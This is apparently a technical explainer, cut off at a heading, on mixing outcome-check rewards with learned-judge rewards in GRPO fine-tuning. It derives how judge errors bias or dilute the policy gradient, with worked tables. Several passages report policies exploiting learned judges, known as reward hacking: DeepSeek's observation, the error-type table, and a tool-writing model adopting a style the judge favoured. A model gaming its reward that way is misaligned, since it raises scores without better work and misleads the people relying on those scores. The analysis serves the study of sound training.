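# Mixing outcome rewards with learned-judge rewards in reinforcement fine-tuning of language models, and how judge noise reaches the policy gradient

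## What are outcome rewards and judge rewards, and why combine them?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after some supervised training on example answers. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely.

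An outcome reward comes from checking the final result, such as whether an answer matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. A judge reward comes from a trained model that rates the response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats training with each as a different kind of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of human preferences as the judge, and mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result. Some developers want both effects, and the obvious way to get them is to add the two rewards. Whether that is wise depends on how the judge's mistakes affect the model's weights.

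### How a reward becomes an update

The policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy. In each round of training, the system draws some prompts, samples rollouts for each, scores them, and adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. The next round samples from the updated policy, so the system only ever rewards responses that the policy already produces.

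The quantity to maximize is the average reward J(θ), where θ stands for the weights. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises J fastest, is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here E means the average over prompts and over rollouts from the current policy. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely, and R(x, y) scales the step in that direction. For one prompt, J is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all responses. The reward does not depend on θ, so the gradient acts only on π, and ∇π equals π · ∇ log π by the chain rule. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over responses sampled from π, which we can estimate from a handful of rollouts.

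The result goes back to Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), which named this family of methods REINFORCE. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for using it on language models with the entire response as a single action, since the reward arrives only at the end. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single number multiplies all of them, whether they belong to a good step or a bad one.

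The formula does not depend on where R came from. If a broken program passes a weak test suite and gets a reward of 1, that reward has the same weight as a reward of 1 for a correct program.

These estimates are very noisy, and the usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. Williams proved that this leaves the expected update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled response. This is because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the model's weights, so the average of ∇ log π is zero, and so is b times that average. A natural choice for b is the policy's average reward on that prompt, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also recommends for low variance.

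Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) estimates that average by brute force. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the G rewards in the group. The advantage replaces the raw reward in the gradient: rollouts above the group's average become more likely, those below it less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per training step. The full GRPO objective has two safeguards besides. It clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, so that no single batch moves the policy too far, and it subtracts a penalty on the policy's distance from a frozen reference model (the KL term, after Kullback–Leibler divergence).

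The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not independent of that reward. This is harmless because, as Lambert shows, subtracting the mean of the other rollouts instead would only multiply the advantage by a constant, G/(G − 1) for a group of G rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation is more of a problem, because it stretches small reward differences in one group to the same size as large differences in another. Some variants of GRPO leave this division out.

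### Outcome checks and learned judges

The outcome reward r is usually 0 or 1. For mathematics, the check extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference. DeepSeek-R1's training prompts required the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could extract it. For code, the check runs the program against a set of test cases. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can verify the proof. These checks all take little compute, and none of them evaluates the model's reasoning.

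The judge score s comes from a trained model, and the models differ in what they learned to predict:

- A **reward model** learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the other. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so the score has no natural zero.
- A **process reward model** scores each step of the reasoning. To get a single s for the rollout, the developer has to combine the step scores, often by taking the minimum or the product, and then one badly misjudged step can sink the whole response.
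- A **prompted judge** is a general language model with written instructions on how to grade. It may or may not get to see a reference answer.

Lambert describes "outcome reward models" as learned models that predict, token by token, whether the final answer will be correct. Despite their name, they are judges in the sense used here, even though their training labels come from outcomes.

Judges are often trained on the judgments of other judges. To train DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept a pair only if the average score difference was large enough, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. That left 66,000 pairs. The shuffling and balancing were meant to counter language models' tendency to prefer answers in a certain position or longer answers.

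Adding the two rewards gives R = r + λs, where the mixing weight λ sets how much the judge counts.

### False positives and false negatives

Either source can give a reward r that differs from the intended reward r*, the one the designer would give with perfect knowledge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, defines two such errors. A false positive rewards a response that deserves no reward, and its rate is the probability of r = 1 given r* = 0. A false negative withholds the reward from a response that deserves it, and its rate is the probability of r = 0 given r* = 1.

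An outcome check typically gives a false negative when a right answer is in the wrong notation, and a false positive when the tests miss a bug in a program. The same definitions apply to a judge once a threshold is set and scores above it count as a pass. Raising the threshold passes fewer bad responses but rejects more good ones. Training on the raw score uses no threshold, so it matters instead whether the judge scores a bad rollout above a good one from the same group, and by how much.

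Whether an outcome reward is correct depends on how r* is defined. Suppose a response reaches the correct answer through nonsensical reasoning. The outcome check is right to reward it if r* means "the final answer is correct", but Gupta and Joshi point out that the same reward is a false positive if r* means "the reasoning is valid".

### Why add a judge at all?

Outcome rewards provide no training signal on many prompts. If all rollouts in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward-driven update. With pass probability p and G independent rollouts, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is about 10% at a pass rate of 25% and about 66% at a pass rate of 5%.

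Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, counted the prompts on which every rollout failed. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, these made up 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 82.9% in the harder set DAPO-MATH. After one epoch of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model's figures were only slightly lower before training, at 41.7% and 79.2%. On these prompts the outcome reward contributes no gradient, leaving only the KL term, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The missing gradient matters less when every rollout passes, since there is little left to learn from those groups. A judge that can tell a near miss from gibberish would give the all-fail groups a reward gradient again.

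Outcome checks also reject correct answers. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and the policy then learns to avoid a correct response. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 250 problems with awkward answer formats, and the strictest one recognized only about a tenth of the correct responses. A reward model does not depend on format in the same way, so it can give such responses some credit, but in these tests it also gave credit to many wrong ones.

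The remaining reason to combine the two rewards is to score qualities that the final answer doesn't reveal, such as sound reasoning. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 correctly answered samples from one vision-language model on each of six benchmarks, which found some with mistakes in the reasoning on all six. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) finds the same thing in text. The reasoning behind correct answers was worst on problems that the model rarely solves, and it stayed poor on those problems throughout training. That analysis used GPT-5-mini, itself a learned judge, to score the reasoning, so the manual check is better evidence that the problem exists.

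In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether outcome-only training also improves a model's reasoning, using 40 puzzle-like tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model. They cut the written reasoning short at every point and measured how much the model's probability for its final answer changed. If it barely changes, the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the reasoning. They also gave the reasoning, with the answer removed, to a second model and checked whether it reached the same answer with and without the question.

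Accuracy rose during training, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy gained more than 50 points. When Yu and colleagues added the two measures to the outcome reward, both improved and accuracy held up. This is decent evidence that a second reward can improve something the outcome reward misses, but weaker evidence for learned judges, since the first measure is computed from the policy's own probabilities, without a judge.

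Models trained only on outcome rewards can also write badly. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, on rule-based rewards alone. It became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. Helpfulness and safety can't be measured by counting words, so DeepSeek used reward models for them.

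### What the judge costs

R1's final training stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts and reward models for general prompts. Its reward formula adds a reasoning term, a general term and a language term, but the sum describes a batch of mixed data, so it is not an example of a judge and an outcome check scoring the same rollout. The developers kept learned reward models away from reasoning tasks because they had seen the policy exploit such models in large-scale training, raising its score without improving its work. Even on general prompts, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

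Tao and colleagues report that naively blending reward-model scores with binary checks on the same rollout tends to destabilize training, so they, like Agrawal and colleagues, restrict where the judge may act.

In the VeriGate measurements, the process reward model's scores agree reasonably well with correctness on MATH-500, a test set drawn from MATH. They agree much less on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions get low scores. DAPO-MATH is also where the judge was needed most, because about four fifths of the prompts produced only failed solutions.

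### A running example

In this invented example, the policy produces eight rollouts for one prompt. The outcome check passes two of them, and the judge gives each of the eight a score between 0 and 1.

| Rollout | Outcome reward r | Judge score s | Outcome-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.58 |
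| 6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.58 |

Rollout 1 is correct and gets a high judge score. Rollout 2 is also correct, but the judge gives it only 0.3, the same as the wrong rollout 4. Rollout 3 is wrong, but its judge score of 0.9 ties for the highest in the group.

With λ = 0, the judge's column has no effect. The mean of r is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so a pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and a failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Code that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gets 0.463, which puts the advantages slightly closer to zero.) The update raises the log-probabilities of rollouts 1 and 2 with equal weight, and lowers that of rollout 3 with the same weight as the other five failures.

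## How does an error in the judge's score reach the policy gradient?

Start with the judge alone, so that each rollout's reward is its judge score s. Write the score as s = r* + e, where r* is the intended reward and e is the judge's error on that rollout. The policy gradient then splits in two:

E[ s · ∇ log π ] = E[ r* · ∇ log π ] + E[ e · ∇ log π ]

The first term is the gradient the designer wants, and the second is the gradient error. It takes each response's error, multiplies it by the direction that makes that response more likely, and averages. For any one prompt, ∇ log π averages to zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline is harmless. When one of two quantities averages to zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so for each prompt

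gradient error = Cov( e, ∇ log π )

A judge can make large errors without changing the expected update, as long as the errors don't correlate with anything the policy's weights affect.

### Three kinds of error

If the judge scores every response to a prompt 0.2 too high, the error e is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero. Subtracting the group mean removes this error exactly, even in a single group. A judge can therefore score geometry answers too low and algebra answers too high without changing the direction of the update, provided its error is the same for all responses to the same problem.

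If e is pure noise, averaging zero and independent of the response, the covariance is again zero. The noise adds variance to each update but no bias. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE and bounds the extra variance. The paper studies policies trained inside a learned simulator, but its result on reward noise doesn't depend on the simulator. With the whole response as one action, the extra variance is at most σ²W²/K, where σ² is the variance of the judge's noise, W² is the average squared length of ∇ log π, and K is the number of rollouts, so doubling the rollouts halves the bound.

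A fixed scoring budget can go toward cleaner scores or toward scoring more rollouts. Timor and colleagues show that, under such a budget, the noise penalty is proportional to the price of a score times its noise variance. Averaging three independent judge calls per rollout triples the price and cuts the variance to a third, so the penalty stays the same. The calculation leaves out the cost of generating rollouts and the ordinary sampling noise that extra rollouts would reduce.

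Judge errors do damage when they depend on the response. Timor and colleagues show that the expected update then equals the true gradient plus the gradient of the average error, so training pushes the policy to increase the judge's error along with the intended reward. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 for every extra hundred words. The policy's weights affect response length, so part of each update makes responses longer. Using more rollouts doesn't remove this bias, because it only makes the estimate of the biased gradient more precise.

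The running example shows how this looks in one group. Assume the outcome check is right about all eight rollouts, so that r* = r, and train on the judge's scores only:

| Rollout | r* | s | Error e | e minus its mean | Judge-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.25 | +1.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.85 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.75 | +1.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.15 | −0.34 |
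| 5–8 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.05 | −0.69 |

The judge scores responses 0.15 too high on average, but this average error drops out of the update, and the errors on rollouts 5 to 8 nearly vanish with it. Almost all the damage comes from the errors on rollouts 2 and 3, which cause the update to make a correct response less likely and a wrong one more likely. The long-run effect depends on why the judge made those two mistakes. If they were random, opposite mistakes in other groups will cancel them out. If rollout 3 scored 0.9 because of its confident tone, the error will recur whenever the policy writes in that tone.

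### A pass/fail judge shrinks the signal

A judge that returns only 0 or 1 can't have noise that averages to zero on every response, because it can only err by scoring a wrong response too high or a right one too low. Gupta and Joshi call these errors random if their probability depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the response, such as its format.

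Take the random case, with false-positive rate ρ+ and false-negative rate ρ−. A wrong response gets an expected score of ρ+ and a right one gets 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both:

E[ s | r* ] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) · r*

The leading ρ+ is the same for every response, so it cancels. What remains is the intended reward times

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

J is the Youden index, the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, not the average reward J(θ) used earlier. When J is between 0 and 1, the gradient error here points exactly opposite to the true gradient, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks. At J = 0 the expected update is zero, and when J is negative it points opposite to the true gradient.

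Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a language model judging MATH-500 answers had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. That gives J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502, so if those errors were random, half of the expected signal would remain. A rule-based checker on the same problems had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, for a J of about 0.90. Gupta and Joshi also list a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, in a test with artificially corrupted wrong answers. Its J is 0.59, close to the language model's, although its errors are mostly false negatives and the language model's are mostly false positives.

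Halving every expected reward gradient is worse than halving the learning rate, because the sampling noise and the KL penalty don't shrink along with it. The KL penalty then has more weight relative to the reward.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor

The factor J is exact when the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives it for Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation, and finds that this division adds a further effect in ordinary GRPO.

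Judge errors change how much the scores spread, and so they change the number GRPO divides by. Let p be the share of responses that are truly correct. The intended reward has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The judge passes a share q = ρ+ + J·p of the responses, so its scores have a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the update relative to clean GRPO is therefore

J · √( p(1 − p) ) / √( q(1 − q) )

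This is also the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the judge with J = 0.502, it is 0.51 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.44 at 25%, and 0.23 at 5%.

Judge errors weaken the training signal most on hard prompts. When rewards are accurate, the few successes on these prompts get large advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small. A judge that passes a third of the failures raises that standard deviation and makes the advantages much smaller.

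### A bound on the bias

The J factor needs random errors. For errors of any kind, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, prove a simple upper bound. They train models on puzzles such as Sokoban and Sudoku, where a solver can check each move, and they ask what happens if the checker is only approximately right. Suppose a pass/fail checker disagrees with the exact one on a fraction ε of the policy's own samples, and ∇ log π never has a length above M. (They write G for M, which here would clash with the group size.) Then

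length of the gradient error ≤ M · ε

The result follows in one step from the formula above, because the error e is 0 where the two checkers agree and ±1 where they disagree. Only a fraction ε of the samples therefore contributes, each by at most M.

Yuan and colleagues' bound covers a single idealized gradient, with a fixed distribution of prompts or puzzle positions, and leaves out clipping and the division by the standard deviation. They don't claim that the actual bias or final performance changes in proportion to the error rate. The actual bias can reach the bound, up to a constant, if the errors fall on samples whose gradients are as long as possible and all point the same way.

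The bias depends heavily on which responses the judge gets wrong, as well as how many. At a pass rate of 25%, the judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives is wrong on 0.75 × 0.336 + 0.25 × 0.162 = 29% of responses, so the bound on the bias is 0.29M. If the errors are random, the bias is 0.498 times the true gradient. That gradient can't be longer than 2p(1 − p)M = 0.375M, so the bias is at most 0.19M, and it only shortens the update. The same number of errors concentrated on one learnable feature could produce a bias of up to 0.29M in a direction unrelated to correctness.

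Even a small ε can be a problem on hard prompts. If only 1% of responses are correct, the true gradient has a norm of at most about 0.02M. A judge that errs on 2% of responses, which would be an excellent benchmark result, can then in the worst case produce an error as large as the true gradient.

### How often does noise flip an advantage?

A score that is unbiased on average can still lead to many mistakes on individual rollouts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many. The paper studies judges that score travel plans for several people with conflicting wishes, but the formula applies to any noisy score in a group.

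In their model, each rollout's score is its true reward plus an independent error with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and variance σ². GRPO compares each score with the group mean, so it sees the true gap from the mean plus the rollout's own error minus the group's average error. A rollout's own error is part of that average and partly cancels, which leaves noise with variance σ²(1 − 1/G) for a group of G. Define the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, as the variance of the true gaps divided by σ². For a rollout whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group mean,

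P(correct sign) = Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an SNR of 1 and eight rollouts, this is Φ(1/√0.875) = Φ(1.07), or about 0.86. So when the noise is as large as the real differences, the update pushes about one such rollout in seven the wrong way. At an SNR of 4 the chance of a correct sign is 98%, and at an SNR of 0.25 it is 70%. It is also 70% at an SNR of 1 for a rollout only half a standard deviation from the mean, so close calls suffer most.

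Zheng and colleagues measured this noise by rewriting each of 60 travel plans 55 times, changing only the presentation, such as the order of the travellers. They also had each judge score the unchanged plan five times, and Gemini-3-Flash gave it the same score each time. But across the rewrites of medium-quality plans for eight people, its scores had a variance of 1.67, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, in a test where bad plans averaged around 3 points. To reach an SNR of 1 with this judge, the plans in a group would have to differ in true quality by about 1.3 points.

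Asking a judge the same question twice can therefore make it look far more reliable than it is. I would not rely too heavily on the 0.86 either, because the formula assumes independent errors, and a judge that reacts the same way to the same phrasing every time makes correlated errors. If the policy can learn which phrasing scores better, the error is systematic, and more rollouts will not remove it.

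### What controlled noise does to a group's advantages

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how judge errors change the advantages. Their judge, GPT-5.5, gives each response a yes or no on each of a list of criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria met. They deliberately flipped some verdicts, recomputed the advantages, and took the cosine similarity between the new advantages and the clean ones. A cosine of 100% means every rollout gets the same relative push as before, and 0% means the two sets of advantages are unrelated. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, this cosine equals the correlation between the two sets of rewards within the group. For the running example, the cosine between the judge-only and outcome-only advantages is 40%.

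With the flips confined to a fixed 30% of the criteria, the similarity fell quickly as the corruption level, which sets the expected number of flips, went up:

| Corruption level | Medical | Science | RaR Science | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 68.9% | 62.2% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.20 | 49.7% | 43.4% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| 0.30 | 30.6% | 26.4% | 21.3% | 25.4% |

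The first increase in the noise level, to 0.10, reduces the similarity the most, by between a third and a half. This is probably because most criteria don't distinguish between the rollouts in a group. In a separate count, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for all rollouts, depending on the dataset and the model. The advantages then depend on the remaining criteria, and flipping a single verdict on a unanimous criterion creates a difference between rollouts where there was none.

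These corruption levels are much higher than the judge's inconsistency across repeated verdicts. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on the same question, any two matched about 95% of the time. Even this small amount of noise changed the rewards. Among pairs of rollouts with different rewards under the usual points system, only 71% kept their order from one round of judging to the next.

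Yazdani and colleagues propose combining the verdicts differently, with a method borrowed from the statistics of exam questions. It estimates how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad, then infers a quality score from the whole pattern of verdicts. At a noise level of 0.20, this raised the similarity by 3 to 7 points when the flips affected a fixed subset of criteria. It did slightly worse than the plain share of criteria met when the noise affected all criteria equally, and also when the judge was lenient towards longer responses. In the leniency test, it scored lower in all 19 comparisons, by 1.2 points on average. This makes sense, because leniency towards long responses raises many verdicts together, much as real quality would.

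The cosine compares advantages within one group, not gradients. A similarity of 50% could mean that half the signal remains, along with either noise that averages out over later groups or a consistent push towards something else. The covariance differs between these two cases even when the cosine is the same.

### Errors that do no harm, or even help

Following the true gradient isn't always the fastest way to a high intended reward, so departures from it, which we have counted as damage so far, aren't always harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some reward errors make no difference and that others speed up learning.

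Their argument rests on how fast a response gains ground. In the simplest version of their model, where responses share no features, each response has its own logit, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. Under gradient training, this logit grows at a rate of

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A common response that is slightly better than average can therefore outgrow a rare one that is much better. Say a mediocre response has a probability of 30% and beats the average by 0.2, while the best response has a probability of 1% and beats it by 0.9. Their logits grow at rates of 0.06 and 0.009. The mediocre response becomes dominant, the average reward rises almost to the reward for that response, and the best response becomes even rarer. The policy then stays near the mediocre response for a long time because the gradient is almost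 zero.

Suppose the judge wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score. The update lowers its probability from the start, and that probability goes to the best response instead. In simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy got stuck on the mediocre response, and the rarer the best response was at the start, the longer it stayed stuck. When they lowered the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best response.

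From this they derive five types of error:

| Judge's mistake | Effect on the intended reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong score, but still below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless, unless the response is one of the best |
| Wrong score on a response the policy almost never gives | Harmless |
| Low score for a mediocre response that is more common than the best one | Can speed up learning |
| Bad response scored above the best one | Can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises and quality falls |
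| Common bad response scored above average but below the best one | Can slow learning, because the policy gets stuck there |

The proof for the second row requires the response's starting probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so a response rare enough to misjudge safely in a short run may not be rare enough in a long one.

The proof that the error can be beneficial is also limited to one prompt, a simple linear policy and exact gradients. If π is the starting probability of the best response, training on the true reward takes a time of at least order π^(−14/13), and training with the error takes at most order π^(−1). The proven advantage grows without limit as π shrinks, but slowly, because the exponents are close. It also depends on the responses having nothing in common. If the mediocre response shares features with the best one, learning it may not necessarily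 delay learning the best one. In mathematics, a nearly correct solution may well share most of its steps with a correct one.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting constraints at once. A partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and a strict reward gave 1 only when the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the strict reward. When the two were about equally easy, the model usually learned both with either reward. There were also exceptions in which the model learned both quickly with partial credit but failed to with the strict reward.

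This affects the main argument for using a judge, which is that it can give credit for near misses when every rollout fails. Partial credit helps a policy that would otherwise never find a correct response, but it can leave a policy stuck when it would otherwise have found one.

The same reasoning suggests a better way to grade judges. The standard measure, ranking accuracy, is how often a reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected ones. Shang and colleagues changed it so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if all the rejected responses still score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the ground truth. The new measure was usually better than ranking accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the best policy, but its correlation with the actual improvement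 stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

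## What direction does the update take when the two rewards are added?

The outcome reward can correct a judge's mistake, because a wrong response with a high judge score still gets an outcome reward of 0. Whether it outweighs the mistake depends on the mixing weight λ and on how much each reward varies within the group. That variation differs between prompts, so a λ that is small enough for one prompt can be too large for another.

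### The summed advantage

Let σr and σs be the standard deviations of r and s within one group, and ρ the correlation between them. The summed reward R = r + λs then has the variance

σR² = σr² + λ²σs² + 2λρσrσs

The last term is the covariance term, and *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes its effect in GRPO. When the two rewards rise and fall together, the term is positive, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation and a rollout at a given distance from the group mean gets a smaller advantage. When the rewards move in opposite directions, the term is negative, and a rollout at the same distance gets a larger advantage.

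A rollout's centred reward is its reward minus the group mean. The centred R is the centred r plus λ times the centred s, so dividing by σR gives

A_R = (σr/σR) · A_r + (λσs/σR) · A_s

where A_r and A_s are the advantages that each reward would produce alone. The judge's influence relative to the outcome reward is therefore λσs/σr, which can be a long way from λ. In the running example, σr is 0.433, σs is 0.292 and ρ is 0.40. Setting λ = 1 looks like equal weighting, but the outcome advantages get a weight of 0.71 and the judge's get 0.48. If the same judge graded from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, σs would be ten times larger and the judge would dominate.

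The correlation between the summed advantages and the outcome advantages follows from the same formula:

corr(A_R, A_r) = (σr + λρσs) / σR

This is negative only if ρ is below −σr/(λσs). Since ρ can't go below −1, the summed update can't oppose the outcome update unless λσs is larger than σr. With the spreads in the running example, that requires a λ above 1.49 and a judge whose scores are strongly negatively correlated with the outcome check. The judge in the example partly agrees with the check, so the correlation stays positive for every λ and falls towards 0.40 as λ grows.

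### Reinforcing a wrong response

That sounds reassuring, but it describes the group as a whole. The advantages of the individual rollouts look like this:

| Rollout | Centred reward | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0.75 + 0.5λ | +1.73 | +1.97 | +2.05 | +2.05 |
| 2 (right) | 0.75 − 0.1λ | +1.73 | +1.38 | +1.07 | +0.64 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.25 + 0.5λ | −0.58 | 0 | +0.41 | +0.88 |
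| 4 (wrong) | −0.25 − 0.1λ | −0.58 | −0.59 | −0.57 | −0.53 |
| 5–8 (wrong) | −0.25 − 0.2λ | −0.58 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Correlation with outcome advantages | | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Once λ exceeds 0.5, the update reinforces rollout 3, an incorrect response. At λ = 1, rollout 3 has an advantage of +0.41, yet the summed advantages still have a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome advantages, so someone monitoring only that correlation would miss the problem. Above λ = 1.67, the update reinforces rollout 3 more strongly than rollout 2, a correct response.

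The threshold has a simple general form. In a group with pass rate p, a failed rollout with judge score s has a centred reward of −p + λ(s − s̄), where s̄ is the group's mean judge score. The update reinforces it when

λ > p / (s − s̄)

This threshold is lower for harder prompts. With one pass in eight instead of two, a failed rollout that the judge scores 0.5 above the mean gains once λ exceeds 0.25. If judge scores lie between 0 and 1, no score can be a full point above the mean, so λ = 1/8 keeps failed rollouts from gaining in every group of eight that has at least one pass. A weight that low also leaves the judge little influence in those groups.

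Correct responses have a matching threshold for λ, (1 − p)/(s̄ − s), above which the update makes them less likely. For rollout 2 the threshold is 7.5, so ordinary weights don't make it less likely. On an easy prompt with seven passes in eight, a correct response that scores 0.5 below the mean becomes less likely once λ exceeds 0.25. Judge errors can therefore most easily make wrong responses to hard prompts more likely and correct responses to easy prompts less likely.

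### A leak in a tool-writing model

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this problem a "gradient leak". They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to write small software tools, each made up of a Python function and a schema, a structured description that a model uses to call the function.

In an early version of the system, the reward for a tool was the sum of a format check, the share of test questions that a model answered correctly with the tool, and half the score from a larger language model acting as judge. If the schema named a function that didn't exist in the code, the tool was useless and the first two terms were zero, but the judge's scoring rule only halved its score. A broken tool with a final judge score of 0.4 would still get a reward of 0.2. Because a broken tool's reward is half its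 final judge score, its advantage is positive whenever that score is more than twice the group's mean reward.

Tam and colleagues connect this flaw to a collapse in one training run. Rewards rose for five steps, then the share of tools that failed the structural check jumped from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. The judge's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

The arithmetic of the leak is right, but I doubt that the leak caused this collapse. The average logged reward at step 5 was about 2.1. The maximum judge score is 1, so a broken tool could earn an above-average reward only in a group whose mean reward was below 0.5, where nearly every tool had failed. Tam and colleagues also write that the system ended broken rollouts before the judge scored them. If so, those rollouts received no judge credit.

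Their other explanation doesn't require a leak. Among the working tools, the judge gave high scores to code split into many helper functions. The policy adopted this style, and with more functions in the code, it put the wrong name in the schema more often. A judge can therefore cause failures by rewarding a habit that makes them more likely, even if it never rewards a failure itself.

Right after step 5, the system also replaced the model that tested the tools, which makes the cause harder to identify. The replacement was probably not the main cause, since the tools that reached the new tester still solved 5.26 of 8 questions on average, compared with 5.44 before.

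Tam and colleagues kept the judge in their final system, but passed its score to the optimizer as a separate reward instead of adding it to the others. In their ablation, accuracy on held-out task types was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it. On a visual question-answering test, both versions scored 42.6%.

### A direct test of the plain sum

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Its policy writes only the reasoning, and a second model with frozen weights turns that reasoning into a program. The outcome reward depends on whether the program passes its tests, and the judge is a reward model that scores the reasoning. One ablation weights the two rewards equally, which corresponds to λ = 1.

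A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained on the outcome reward alone averaged 52.28% accuracy on four code benchmarks. Adding the judge's score lowered the average to 51.55%. The difference is about nine test items out of some 1,200, which is too small to conclude that the judge did harm. But the judge didn't help, and accuracy on one of the benchmarks, HumanEval, fell from 70.12% to 65.85%.

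The reward model did well when Han and colleagues tested it on held-out mathematics problems, scoring the reference reasoning above a damaged copy in 99% of pairs. But the researchers had inserted the faults in the damaged copies, such as a wrong operation or a dropped case, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how well the judge ranks eight attempts by the policy itself. They suspect that the policy produced reasoning that was coherent and scored well but was too abstract or misleading for the second model to use. Their full method, which multiplies the judge's score by a measure of how much the reasoning helped the second model, reached 54.89%.

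### Uniform groups: λ drops out

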